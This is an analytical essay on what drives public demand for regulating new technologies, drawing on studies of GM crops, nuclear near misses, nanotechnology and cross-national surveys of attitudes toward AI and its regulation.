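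Switzerland has tighter limits on phone masts than most of Europe, yet 74% of respondents in a Swiss survey on 5G saw a need for more regulation, and 52% would have voted against the technology, according to the science news service idw. This does not refute the theory that demand falls when regulation increases, because demand can fall and still be high. The Swiss may have strict limits because they want a lot of regulation. Many respondents may also not have known what the limits were, in which case the limits could not have reduced their demand for more.

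No published study appears to have tested whether an AI law changed public trust or demand for further AI rules. In a 2026 Annenberg survey, 65% of Americans said government had regulated AI too little, but a survey from a single date can't show whether existing laws had already reduced demand. Researchers could make a comparison like the one in Vermont by surveying states that pass AI laws at different times, preferably with the same question in each. They would also have to ask whether people had noticed the law, because few people will ever read an AI developer's safety report, whereas Vermonters could see a label on a cereal box.

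### Which law a new technology falls under

Existing law can also settle how strictly a society treats a technology before most people have heard of it, as happened with GM crops. In 1986 the White House issued the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which placed GM crops under laws that already covered ordinary products. The Department of Agriculture regulated them as possible plant pests, the Environmental Protection Agency regulated those that produced their own insecticide, and the Food and Drug Administration treated them as food. *Public Acceptance of Plant Biotechnology and GM Crops* describes the principle of "substantial equivalence", under which a GM food needed no label if its composition matched that of a conventional food.

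In 1990 the European Community, the EU's predecessor, adopted a directive that regulated organisms based on how they were made. Anyone who wanted to release a genetically modified organism had to submit a risk assessment and get consent first, even for a plant chemically identical to an ordinary one.

Politics might explain why the two systems diverged. Denmark, for example, passed its own restrictive gene technology law in 1986. Consumers' reactions to GM food cannot explain the divergence, because shops did not sell the first GM tomato until 1994.

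The choice of law affected which side later had to push for change. Americans who wanted GM food labelled or restricted had to get a new law passed, while Europeans who wanted it treated like other food had to get an existing law changed. Even if public opinion had been the same in both places, inertia would have favoured the crops in the United States and their opponents in Europe.

The legal category may also have influenced opinion. *Public Acceptance of Plant Biotechnology and GM Crops* reports that most American consumers were barely aware of the growing use of GM crops, and that over 70% of Oregon's voters rejected mandatory labels in 2002. People are unlikely to object to an ingredient they do not know they are eating. Later campaigns for labels show that this did not last. Europe and America also differ in too many ways to tell how much of their difference in opinion came from the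 law.

The rules for a gene-edited crop depend heavily on whether it is classed as genetically modified, since gene editing can change a plant's DNA without adding genes from another species. In 2016 the US Department of Agriculture decided that its GM rules didn't cover a mushroom edited to resist browning, because it contained no DNA from a plant pest. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that gene-edited crops were GMOs and had to go through the full procedure. Crops that breeders had mutated at random with radiation or chemicals remained exempt because, the court said, those methods had a long safety record. Gene editing therefore faced stricter rules in the EU than these less precise methods, mainly because it was newer.

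The EU has been slow to loosen its GM rules for gene-edited plants. The European Commission proposed a reform in 2023, and negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement in December 2025, leaving the formal votes for 2026. The agreement would treat an edited plant much like a conventional one if ordinary breeding could have produced the same changes. Seed from these plants would still need a label, and plants edited to tolerate herbicides would not qualify. Plants with larger changes would stay under the GM rules.

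Restrictions can also become self-sustaining because they stop people from gathering evidence. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued* gives the example of reflecting sunlight to cool the planet. Opponents of experiments argue that nobody has shown the method to be safe, but one reason for the lack of evidence is that opponents have blocked even small experiments. This is the reverse of Collingridge's dilemma, in which a technology becomes too entrenched to restrict.

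### Blame for approving and for blocking

Regulators may also restrict a technology more than the public wants, because people blame them more for approving a harmful product than for blocking a useful one. If an agency approves a product that kills people, the victims can be identified and the press asks who signed the approval, but nobody can tell which patients a blocked product would have saved. AI Impacts argues that regulators therefore have a strong incentive to avoid harm and little incentive to seek benefits.

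A regulator who gets more blame for each death than credit for each life saved can block a technology that would save far more people than it kills. Suppose a new vaccine has a 95% chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 5% chance of causing 2,000 deaths. On average it saves 950 people and kills 100, so approving it looks right. But if the regulator gets only a tenth as much credit for each life saved as blame for each death, her expected credit is 95 and her expected blame is 100, so she blocks it.

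AI Impacts bases its argument on three cases in which societies held back a valuable technology: nuclear power, geoengineering to cool the planet, and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives, but researchers ran the first one only after regulators had approved several vaccines. The group calls some of its conclusions very speculative. Because it chose only cases of restraint, they are also poor evidence of how often regulators suffer for being too cautious.

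People harmed by restrictions on a technology sometimes campaign to loosen them. In 1988 AIDS activists protested at the headquarters of the Food and Drug Administration to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and the agency later sped up its approvals for serious diseases. The people harmed by the delay knew who they were and had organised. Such campaigns are much rarer when a technology's benefits would be spread thinly over everyone, as with cleaner air from replacing coal.

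The effect of the asymmetry also depends on the law that governs a technology. It matters most where products need official approval before they can be sold, as with GM crops in Europe. National governments there have repeatedly failed to reach the majority needed to accept or reject a GM crop for food or feed, so the European Commission has to decide and take the criticism. Where a firm can sell a product unless an agency intervenes, there may be no approval decision to regret.

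For the largest dangers, blame could even make regulators too lenient, because there is a limit to how much blame one person can suffer. Suppose a technology would almost certainly save 1,000 lives but has a 0.1% chance of killing 100 million people. Its expected death toll is 100,000, so a regulator should block it. But if the worst she can suffer is losing her career, and she fears that as much as being blamed for 2,000 deaths, her expected blame is equivalent to that for only 2 deaths. Her expected credit is about 100 on the same scale, so she approves the technology.

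## Perceived control over exposure, over the technology and over its makers

A regulator who blocks a technology achieves little if its developers ignore her. People deciding whether to support a restriction may therefore consider whether it would work, as well as how dangerous the technology is. Perceived control, the belief that someone can keep a risk within bounds, covers both judgements, so it helps to split it into three beliefs:

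| Kind of control | The belief | Relation to demand for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | I can avoid the harm | Close to none, though low control goes with dread |
| Technical | Engineers can keep the technology safe | People who believe it want less restriction |
| Institutional | Government can make developers obey | People who believe it may want more restriction |

A person can feel any combination of control over exposure, over the technology and over its makers. An airline passenger can do nothing about a failing engine, but she may trust the engineers who built it and the authority that inspects it.

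Technical and institutional control probably work together. Suppose a restriction would prevent harm *H* if every developer obeyed it, and would cost *C*. Someone who expects it to prevent only a share *p* of that harm in practice supports it if *pH* > *C*. If the cost is 20, her answer depends on both beliefs:

| Value of *pH* | Expects developers to obey (*p* = 0.8) | Expects them to cheat (*p* = 0.2) |
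|---|---|---|
| Trusts the engineers (*H* = 10) | 8, so she opposes the rule | 2, so she opposes it |
| Doubts the engineers (*H* = 50) | 40, so she supports it | 10, so she opposes it |

Someone who doubts the engineers will demand restriction only if she also thinks the rule would work. Otherwise she is resigned, believing the technology is dangerous but seeing no point in the rule. A survey that asked only about the rule would count her among people who like the technology. In practice, people may also support a rule they expect to fail, to register their disapproval. No published study appears to have directly tested whether doubt about the engineers and belief in the rule's effectiveness combine in this way.

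### Avoiding the harm oneself

The 2013 survey by Fox-Glassman and Weber measured personal control with two of its nine scales, one for how voluntary a risk is and one for whether someone exposed to it can avoid death or serious injury "by personal skill or diligence". Participants rated nuclear power the most involuntary and least controllable of the 30 items. Risks rated more involuntary were usually rated less controllable (a correlation of −0.80 between involuntariness and control), but commercial aviation was an exception. Participants thought that people fly by choice, yet they rated aviation almost as uncontrollable as nuclear power.

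People dreaded an item more when they had less control over it (a correlation of −0.70). But across the 30 published averages, the correlation between control and the logarithm of the safety improvement people wanted is only about −0.1. Participants thought aviation could be somewhat riskier and still be acceptable, but they wanted nuclear power made safer. They wanted a much bigger improvement in skiing, although they thought a skier had a good deal of control.

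Control did not make things seem safer either. When Fox-Glassman and Weber held the other eight scales constant, an item rated one point more controllable had a perceived risk about 15 points higher. This may be a quirk of the list, since handguns and smoking are both dangerous and fairly controllable, and 30 items are few for fitting nine overlapping scales.

People may also think they have control when they have none. The American psychologist Ellen Langer called this the illusion of control. In 1975 she described an office lottery in which some workers chose their own ticket and others were given one. Asked what they would sell it for, the choosers wanted $8.67 on average and the others $1.96, though every ticket had the same chance of winning.

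Choice may not cause the illusion of control, however. In 2021 Joowon Klusowski, Deborah Small and Joseph Simmons reported 17 experiments with almost 11,000 participants, in which choosing between equivalent options rarely made people think they were more likely to win. When it did seem to have this effect, some participants had already believed that the options were different.

In 1981 the Swedish psychologist Ola Svenson reported that 93% of a group of American students thought they drove more skilfully than the group's median driver. This overconfidence need not weaken support for rules, because a driver who thinks she is excellent may still want strict limits on everybody else. Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants wanted cars made much safer, although they thought drivers had moderate control. The illusion of control matters even less for catastrophic technologies, since few people imagine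 that their own skill would protect them from a nuclear war.

### Keeping the technology safe

Leaders have often known less than they thought about their own and their opponents' nuclear weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the US Navy dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. President Kennedy and his advisers did not know that the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo, or that Soviet troops in Cuba already had short-range nuclear weapons, which they might have used against an American invasion. Both facts became public only decades later.

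The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas argues that accounts crediting careful management for the peaceful end of the Cuban missile crisis leave out luck, and encourage later leaders to think they could manage another such crisis. Kennedy was not complacent, though, even without knowing the details. His aide Theodore Sorensen recalled that Kennedy put the odds of war at between one in three and even.

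Leaders have also found it hard to verify control over their own country's weapons. As US defence secretary in the 1960s, McNamara promoted electronic locks that would stop anyone from launching a missile without a code. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had set the codes on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros, and that McNamara was shocked when Blair told him. The Air Force denies ever using that code. If Blair is right, McNamara believed for decades in locks that gave almost no protection.

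False alarms are more mixed evidence of how well people control a technology. In November 1979, data from a training exercise entered the live American warning system, which then showed a large Soviet missile attack. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip caused another false warning. Both times, officers checked other sensors and found no missiles. As is usual with near misses, people can cite these events as a reason to trust the system, because the checks worked, or to doubt it, because the alarms happened.

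The public could hardly respond to these failures while governments kept them secret. Perceived control can therefore stay high simply because the evidence against it is classified. In 1961 newspapers reported the bomber crash at Goldsboro, but not how close one of the two bombs had come to exploding. A government weapons engineer wrote in 1969 that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a disaster, and his memo became public only in 2013. Flights with armed bombers continued until 1968, when a bomber crashed in Greenland and scattered radioactive material over the ice, two years after a similar accident in Spain. The United States then stopped the flights. These two visible accidents, which also caused trouble with allies, had more effect on the policy than the secret near-explosion at Goldsboro.

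Even a safeguard that visibly works may not calm people. Singer (2024), in *Public Opinion and National Security*, studied Israelis during the 2014 war in Gaza, when the Iron Dome defence system intercepted about 90% of the rockets it targeted. Injuries to Israeli civilians fell from roughly one for every five rockets that arrived in 2008, before the system existed, to one for every 50 by 2014. Sirens still sounded whenever a rocket threatened an inhabited area, and people had 15 to 90 seconds to reach a shelter.

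Singer matched records of the sirens in each locality to a survey of 705 Israelis from July 2014. He estimated how an average Jewish Israeli's views varied with the number of sirens she had heard:

| Predicted share | No sirens | 50 sirens |
|---|---|---|
| Supports a limited ground operation | 57% | 89% |
| Supports a ground operation to topple Hamas | 31% | 56% |
| Supports an immediate ceasefire | 36% | 15% |
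| Supports talks with the Palestinian Authority | 67% | 47% |
| Satisfied with the government's performance | 85% | 87% |

The pattern held after he allowed for distance from Gaza and for how people had voted in 2013. He suggests that people respond to the threat even if nothing hits them, because a siren brings back earlier trauma and leaves them unsure whether this rocket will get through.

The study does not rule out that Iron Dome affected opinion, because everyone in the survey lived under the same national system and there was no unprotected group for comparison. Singer also could not control for the few injuries and the damage, which were probably more common where more sirens sounded. Protection may even have made people more hawkish, because supporting a ground war is less frightening when few enemy rockets can reach one's home.

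Supporting an attack on Hamas is also quite different from supporting limits on a technology. The closest parallel would be a reactor whose emergency systems worked perfectly but set off an evacuation siren every week. Engineers could count each shutdown as a success while the neighbours increasingly wanted the plant closed.

Two studies of what the public wants from AI regulation also contain some evidence about technical control. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers that 1,099 US adults gave in mid-2023, including whether they trusted the creators of an AI to "control all current and future versions" of it. The published average for that question appears to be a copying error, but the other averages imply that more people said no than yes. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in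 December 2025. Those who thought AI's consequences were unpredictable more strongly preferred regulation that put safety ahead of innovation.

### Making developers obey

The 2023 survey is the best available evidence on institutional control. Bullock and colleagues measured trust in three things, each with an average of several questions:

- Government: whether respondents trusted governments as part of the AI system, and two questions on whether governments have the power to regulate AI development.
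- AI companies: whether respondents trusted them, whether they put safety over profits, and whether they can control the AI they create.
- AI itself: whether respondents trusted chatbots, large language models, robots and game-playing AI.

They then estimated how well each kind of trust predicted support for two policies, a slowdown and a ban. The slowdown measure covered public campaigns and government regulation to slow AI development. The ban measure covered smarter-than-human AI, the data centres that could train it, and sentient AI. The figures below are in standard deviations, so 0.23 for trust in government means that someone with one standard deviation more trust was 0.23 standard deviations higher in support for the policy.

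| Predictor | Slowdown | Ban | Slowdown, holding perceived risk constant | Ban, holding perceived risk constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.11 | −0.14 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI | −0.37 | −0.39 | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | – | – | 0.49 | 0.59 |

People who trusted AI and its makers wanted less restriction, as the idea of technical control predicts. Much of that link disappeared once the researchers held perceived risk constant, perhaps because trust makes AI seem less dangerous. The measure of trust in AI companies also combines belief in their competence with belief in their good intentions, so it is impossible to tell which mattered.

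Bullock and colleagues write that "Individuals with higher trust in government favor regulation", but this is true only when they compare people who trust AI companies and AI equally, as they did for the positive figures in the table. In the raw data, people who trusted governments more were *less* likely to want a slowdown (a correlation of −0.28), and the full government measure had almost no correlation with wanting one (−0.05). People who trusted governments also tended to trust AI companies and AI, which went with wanting less restriction.

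Most of the positive effect also seems to come from the two questions about power. When the researchers dropped them and kept only the question on trust, the figure fell from 0.23 to 0.09 for a slowdown and from 0.20 to 0.09 for a ban. Respondents distinguished trust from power. On scales from 1 to 7, their trust in governments averaged 3.09, while their agreement that governments can effectively enforce AI regulations averaged 4.79. People who distrust their government may still want it to restrict AI if they think it can.

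This fits the claim that people want rules more when they think the rules will be enforced, but the survey cannot establish it, because people who already want AI slowed down have a reason to believe that governments could do it. The analysis also simply added the effects of the different beliefs together, so it did not test whether doubts about AI matter more among people who believe in enforcement.

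Some respondents may agree with whatever a survey puts to them. All the statements about risk and bans were worded so that agreement meant more concern or more support, which could have inflated the 0.59 in particular. One of the three statements about a slowdown was worded the opposite way, which would have reduced the problem for that measure.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* seems to contradict these results. Its respondents rated their agreement that AI "requires regulation" from 1 to 7. After adjusting for country, perceived risk and other characteristics, people with high trust in government scored only 0.12 points above people with low trust, a difference that could be due to chance. People who saw AI as a high risk scored 0.63 points above those who saw it as a low risk. People with high trust in technology firms were no less supportive of regulation, and they had about 30% higher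 odds of supporting it in a second model, which divided respondents into supporters and everyone else.

The two studies mostly agree about government. Trust in government had a small effect in one and no clear effect in the other, and only the 2023 survey measured belief in its power to regulate. The studies disagree about companies, but their questions were very different. Someone who trusts AI firms can easily agree that AI requires regulation, especially if she expects sensible rules that the firms will follow, but she is less likely to want the firms slowed down. The samples also differed, since one was American and the other covered seven countries, including China and India.

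Trust had a clearer effect on who people wanted in charge. When respondents in the seven-country study chose between proposed regulations, they picked a proposal about 3 percentage points more often if government authorities had developed it than if technology firms had. This preference was stronger among people who trusted government and weaker among those who trusted the firms, though even people with high trust in the firms slightly preferred government. Brazilians, however, slightly preferred the firms. The study suggests that people turn to private regulators where the state seems poorly equipped to govern a complex technology. If so, some people who doubt government look for another regulator rather than becoming resigned.

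### If the technology seems unstoppable

People might also think a restriction is pointless because the technology will arrive anyway. Psychologists have found that people often come to approve of what they cannot avoid. In 2012 Kristin Laurin and colleagues told participants about a plan to lower speed limits. Compared with a control group, participants viewed the plan more favourably if they read that it would definitely become law, and less favourably if they read that there was still a small chance it would fail. In a later study, Laurin found that people in San Francisco became more positive about a ban on plastic water bottles as soon as it took effect.

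If the same thing happens with dangerous technologies, people who think advanced AI is inevitable will find reasons to like it and will want fewer limits. But these experiments were about restrictions, so they support at least as strongly the prediction that people would get used to a ban on AI if they thought it was certain. They also suggest that a ban would provoke the most opposition if it might still collapse. No published study appears to have told a randomly chosen half of its participants that a dangerous technology was inevitable and then measured support for restricting it.

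An international race is a more specific reason for doubt. Even if a government can control every developer within its borders, foreign developers can continue. In the model above, *p* falls because the rule prevents less of the harm, and *C* rises because the country also loses ground to its rivals. Someone who reasons like this should oppose a national slowdown but may strongly support a treaty.

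In the closest experiment, conducted in spring 2024, Singer asked 2,500 people in Taiwan whether they would accept a 10% rise in the cost of living to preserve the island's technological advantage. Those who first read about China's progress in chip manufacturing were about 7% more likely to accept. News of a competitor's progress might also make people more willing to give up safety rules that slow their own industry, but the experiment did not test this.

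The seven-country survey gives little sign that competition has destroyed support for regulating AI. Respondents in the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, agreed more strongly than the seven-country average that AI requires regulation. Americans also clearly preferred proposals that put safety ahead of innovation. Competition may, however, have affected support for international rules. Respondents overall chose international proposals about 3 points more often than national ones, but Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. If people in the two leading countries had mainly feared that domestic rules wouldn't restrain foreign rivals, they should have favored international rules the most. They may instead have doubted that rivals would honor an agreement, or wanted to keep their lead.

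## Why countries and groups differ

Americans, Chinese and Brazilians disagreed in that survey about who should write the rules for AI, although they were answering the same questions about the same technology. Scholars have offered three main explanations for such differences:

- Values: people fear the technologies that threaten their preferred way of organising society.
- Institutions: countries have different ways of testing claims about danger and turning them into law.
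- National experience: people whose country grew rich quickly with the help of new technology trust the next one.

If values matter most, people within one country should split along similar lines over many technologies. If institutions matter most, two countries with equally worried publics could have very different laws. If national experience matters most, a country's past growth should predict how optimistic its people are.

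### Values and the nanotechnology experiment

In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people choose which dangers to worry about in ways that support their idea of a good society. Researchers who test this "cultural theory" usually place people on two scales. One runs from hierarchy (society should have fixed ranks) to egalitarianism (it should not), and the other from individualism (people should look after themselves) to communitarianism (the community should look after them).

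Egalitarians and communitarians can be expected to see danger in industry readily, because danger is a reason to limit private profit. Individualists and people who favour hierarchy can be expected to dismiss such danger, individualists because it would justify interfering with markets, and people who favour hierarchy because it implies that those in charge have failed.

In *Affect, Values, and Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues tested the theory on a technology few people knew about. In December 2006 they surveyed about 1,850 US adults on nanotechnology, the making of things at the scale of atoms and molecules. About 1,500 participants read only a short definition. The other 350 also read one paragraph on possible benefits, such as new treatments for disease, and one on possible risks, such as particles that harm people who breathe them in. Everyone then rated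 the risks against the benefits from 1 (risks greatly outweigh benefits) to 4 (benefits greatly outweigh risks).

| Average answer (1 to 4) | Definition only | Definition and both paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian individualists | 2.56 | 2.60 |
| Hierarchical communitarians | 2.63 | 2.47 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |

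The extra information did not change the overall average, but it seems to have increased disagreement between people with different values. Hierarchical individualists were slightly less favourable than egalitarian communitarians among people who read only the definition, but 0.24 points more favourable among those who read both paragraphs. The order of liberals and conservatives also reversed.

The differences are small, and so are the groups, with 350 people divided into four types and fewer than 100 in each. Kahan and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which make statistical significance easier to reach, but the widening of the gap between egalitarians and supporters of hierarchy was still only borderline significant. Among the informed groups, the least favourable was the hierarchical communitarians, for whom the theory predicts opposing influences. Participants judged nanotechnology's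 risks against its benefits, which is different from saying whether the government should restrict it.

Kahan and colleagues thought nanotechnology might become as divisive as nuclear power. It has not since become a major partisan issue in the United States. Perhaps most people never received even two paragraphs of information about it, because politicians and campaigners rarely discussed it.

### How much values explain

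Among participants who had read only the definition, values explained almost none of the variation. Hierarchy uniquely explained about 0.1% (its semi-partial coefficient, 0.038, squared), and individualism explained even less. Whether nanotechnology made people feel good or bad explained about 11%.

In the 1990s Sjöberg, the critic of averaged risk ratings, argued more generally that cultural theory's scales explained only a small share of the variation in perceived risk, often about 5%. Paul Slovic and Ellen Peters replied in 1998 that the percentage of variance explained can make an important relationship look trivial.

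An invented example supports their reply by showing how values that only weakly predict one person's view can still decide which town passes a ban. Suppose 60% of egalitarians and 40% of everyone else want to ban a technology. If the two groups are equally large, the correlation between values and opinion is 0.2, so values explain only 4% of the variation in opinion. But 58% of people want the ban in a town where 90% are egalitarians, compared with 42% in a town where 10% are.

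Berkeley, California, may be a real-world example of this. In December 2006 it became the first US government body to regulate nanotechnology, with a disclosure rule for laboratories and factories. The city's hazardous waste director had never heard of nanotechnology until the University of California proposed a laboratory there. Kahan and colleagues suspect that Berkeley acted because so many of its residents are egalitarian and communitarian, but one case is not enough to test that explanation.

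Values may also shape people's views on regulating a technology more than their other attitudes toward it. In the survey by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, values explained support for regulating AI much better than support for using it.

Another criticism concerns Douglas and Wildavsky's portrayal of environmental protest groups as something like sects, held together by a shared suspicion of the outside world. Freudenburg and Pastor (1992), in *Public Responses to Technological Risks*, reviewed case studies of local disputes and found mostly angry but rational people who had previously led quite conservative private lives. Many had become activists because somebody proposed a hazardous facility nearby, leaving them no real choice but to accept it or protest. Freudenburg and Pastor recommended studying the companies and agencies that impose such risks and define what counts as progress, instead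 of looking only at the protesters' values.

### How countries settle what counts as proof

Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and the state at Harvard University, compared the politics of biotechnology in the United States, Britain and Germany in *Designs on Nature* (2005). She argues that each country has its own accepted way of showing the public that a claim is true. Americans expect rival experts to challenge each other, often in court, and give great weight to numbers. The British rely more on people with a record of public service and on demonstrations that anyone can see. Germans expect a committee that represents the main interests to agree on a position.

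A government can fail to persuade the public to accept a technology if it hasn't met its own country's standards for trustworthy advice. In 1990 the British agriculture minister, John Gummer, tried to feed his young daughter a beefburger on camera to show that beef was safe despite an epidemic of mad cow disease. In 1996 the government announced that the disease had probably spread to people. When shipments of American GM soya reached Europe later that year, people had much less trust in official assurances about food.

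Jasanoff's account fits these events well, but it would be hard to refute, because with only three countries a researcher can find a national style that matches each outcome after the fact. The styles are also hard to separate from values. Germany banned most research on human embryos in 1990, the same year Britain chose to license it. Germany's memory of Nazi medicine probably influenced that decision as much as its committees did.

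The political scientist David Vogel makes a claim that is easier to test. In *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), he argues that from the 1960s until about 1990 the United States usually had stricter health, safety and environmental rules than Europe, and that Europe has often been stricter since. For example, the United States was early to ban most aerosol sprays containing CFCs. Later it was the EU that restricted growth hormones in beef and made chemical companies supply safety data before selling their products. National values are unlikely to have swapped places within a decade, so Vogel points to politics:

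- Food scares and other failures made European voters demand more protection, while Americans had fewer such shocks.
- American parties became polarised over regulation, and Republicans blocked new rules.
- American courts and officials increasingly asked for scientific proof of harm before an agency could act, while the EU wrote precaution into its law.

The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener and his colleagues suspected that famous disputes gave a misleading picture of how Europe and the United States differ on risk. In a study included in their book *The Reality of Precaution* (2011), they listed almost 3,000 risks, drew 100 at random, and coded which side regulated each one more strictly in every year from 1970 to 2004. On average they found no significant difference. Europe became modestly stricter relative to the United States after about 1990, but the most common trend for a single risk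 was no change. Each side was stricter about some risks, such as GM food in Europe and, in the United States, fine particles in the air and blood donors who might carry mad cow disease.

This refutes the idea that Europeans are simply more cautious than Americans, but not Vogel's account of the best-known disputes. If every risk on the list was equally likely to be selected, each famous dispute had about a 1 in 30 chance of being in the random sample of 100, and the sample would probably include none of a given dozen. The sample also gave minor hazards the same weight as major ones. Vogel's cases are probably more relevant to technologies that could cause a catastrophe, though he did not choose them at random.

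AI laws give some support to the view that institutions matter more than public worry. In a survey of 25 countries, Pew Research Center (2025) found that about half of adults in the United States, Italy and Greece were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Italy and Greece are subject to the EU's AI Act, while the United States had no comparable federal law. In South Korea only 16% were mainly concerned, the lowest share in the survey, yet its parliament had passed a general AI law in 2024, though that law promotes the industry as well as regulating it. Across these four countries, the level of public concern was a poor predictor of AI law.

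### Fast growth and faith in the next technology

People in poorer countries are mostly more optimistic about AI. Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI* reports that, in polling by the research company Ipsos, people in every country polled with a GDP per person below $36,000 expected more benefits than drawbacks from AI. The United States, Switzerland, the Netherlands and Norway were among the most cautious. *Global Technology Climate*, a survey by the German market research institute NIM, found the same pattern for technology in general, with a strong negative correlation between GDP per person and optimism.

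The explanation from national experience concerns growth, though, which is not the same as income. A poor country may have stagnated for decades, and some rich ones became rich within living memory. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review, gives the highest and lowest figures from one comparison, which the table sets beside a rough description of each economy:

| Economy | Supports AI | Income today | Growth since 1990 |
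|---|---|---|---|
| India | 84.5% | Low | Fast |
| Singapore | 82.7% | Very high | Fast |
| Taiwan | 80.1% | High | Fast |
| Poland | 53.9% | Fairly high | Fast |
| Czech Republic | 53.0% | High | Moderate |
| France | 43.4% | High | Slow |

Growth fits these six better than income does, because income cannot explain Singapore or Taiwan. Growth also fits Pew's figures for South Korea and Greece. South Korea was much poorer than Greece in 1980 and is now richer, and far fewer South Koreans are mainly concerned about AI. But Poland's income per person has roughly tripled since 1990, and Poles are still not enthusiastic. Australia went almost thirty years without a recession, and about half of Australians are mainly concerned.

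Expectations of future growth may matter more than memories of past growth. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, based on a 2025 survey of 30 countries, suggests that excitement about AI is tied to people's economic outlook. Pew Research Center (2025) found that recent GDP growth was somewhat correlated with views of a country's longer-term economic future, so past growth could influence attitudes by shaping expectations, though only weakly. Poorer countries may also have more to gain from AI. For example, a chatbot that gives passable medical advice is more useful in a district with no doctor than in a wealthy city with many.

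A country's political system is another possible cause. Kiss and Rosa-García (2025), in *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, analysed average attitudes in 47 countries. People in emerging economies accepted and trusted AI more than people elsewhere, and adding a democracy index to the model shrank that gap by 35–40%. Each additional point on the 0–10 democracy index was associated with 0.13 points less acceptance of AI. Controlling for income, education, age, sex and AI literacy reduced this figure to 0.05.

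Kiss and Rosa-García suggest that people used to opaque decisions by governments may mind opaque decisions by machines less. The same correlation between democracy and attitudes to AI would appear if a freer press reported more of AI's failures, or if respondents disliked criticising a technology their government promotes. Kiss and Rosa-García's full model estimates 11 effects from only 47 countries, and it leaves out growth rates, so it cannot show whether fast growth would explain the gap better than democracy does.

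Trust in government seems to explain only some of the differences. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes Southeast Asian countries as the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their governments to regulate it. In Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, 89% of Indians trusted their country to regulate AI, compared with 22% of Greeks. Australians were as concerned about AI as Greeks, although about two thirds or more of them trusted their country to regulate it.

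Distrust of government can even make AI more attractive. *WEIRD institutions and consumers' perceptions of artificial intelligence in 31 countries* found that trust in AI was lower in richer and better-educated countries, and mentioned that people whose officials are corrupt or inconsistent may prefer an algorithm. A country's optimism about AI could therefore come from either trust in its government or distrust of it.

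*Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) has the best data for comparing values with national experience. It uses World Values Survey answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries. General optimism about science and technology was the strongest predictor of believing that AI is good for humanity, and was among the leading predictors in every country. That fits the idea that people who trust earlier technologies tend to trust new ones. However, the group of countries most favourable to AI was religious and traditional, and not especially optimistic about science. Optimism about science therefore seems to explain differences in attitudes to AI within countries better than differences between them.

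Flanders and Nungsari also sorted respondents into 11 profiles by their values and social position, without using their views on AI. The share who thought AI was good for humanity ranged from 49% in the least favourable profile to 62% in the most favourable, so the profiles can account for less than 2% of the variation between individuals. A country made up entirely of the most favourable profile would be only 13 points ahead of one made up entirely of the least favourable, whereas India was 41 points ahead of France in the earlier comparison. The two surveys asked different questions, but values alone are unlikely to produce gaps that large.

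### Why national averages mislead

Some of the gap between rich and poor countries probably comes from who answers the surveys. Ipsos polls mostly online, and it warns that its samples in countries such as India and Indonesia are more urban, educated and affluent than the population. Suppose half of a country is online, and 80% of those people like AI but only 40% of the rest do. The true figure would be 60%, but an online survey would find 80%. The error would be very small in a rich country where almost everyone is online. Ipsos's 2026 survey of 32 countries again found more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America, but repeating an online survey does not remove this bias.

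The World Risk Poll reaches many people whom online surveys miss, and its results differ from theirs. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The world is split on its trust in artificial intelligence* reports answers from 125,000 people in 121 countries in 2021. About 39% thought AI would mostly help people in their country over the next 20 years and 28% thought it would mostly harm them, with distrust in low-income regions and optimism in centres of the technology industry. Perhaps AI is popular in middle-income countries but not in the poorest, or perhaps the online surveys had unrepresentative samples in poor countries. The answers also predate ChatGPT. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2026 Methodology* (2026), the latest wave interviewed 143,459 people in 140 countries in 2025, but its new questions were mainly about climate and disasters.

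People in different countries also use answer scales differently. In some countries respondents tend to agree with whatever they read, and in others they avoid the ends of the scale. *Beyond the machine* found that average trust in AI, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 3.41 in Japan and 2.48 in Britain. Japanese respondents are known for choosing middle answers, which would pull their average towards 4. But this habit could explain the whole gap only if about 60% of them chose 4 whatever they thought, so some of the difference is probably real.

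A tendency to agree could also distort Kiss and Rosa-García's results, because their measure of AI literacy includes people's ratings of their own skill with AI.

"AI" does not mean the same thing everywhere. In *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, Lau and Nugroho describe test interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and Britain. Most took AI to mean chatbots, and some South Africans called every AI tool "ChatGPT". Asked whether AI made them more hopeful or more worried, many refused to choose, including an Indian woman who was "70% hopeful and 30% worried". Gallup therefore asks about each feeling separately in its 2026 poll of more than 140 countries. The poll first asks whether people have heard of AI. In the World Values Survey data, about 12% of respondents had not.

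### Differences within countries

Men usually see less risk in technology than women do. In the nanotechnology study, among people who read only the definition, men averaged 2.81 and women 2.50, a bigger gap than any between the cultural groups. White participants averaged 2.67 and Black participants 2.32. Among those who read both paragraphs, the racial gap was twice as wide, though perhaps only about 40 of them were Black. One explanation is that white men have had more power over technology and received more of its benefits. Kahan has argued elsewhere that the effect comes mainly from white men with hierarchical and individualist values, whose status depends on the activities that critics call dangerous.

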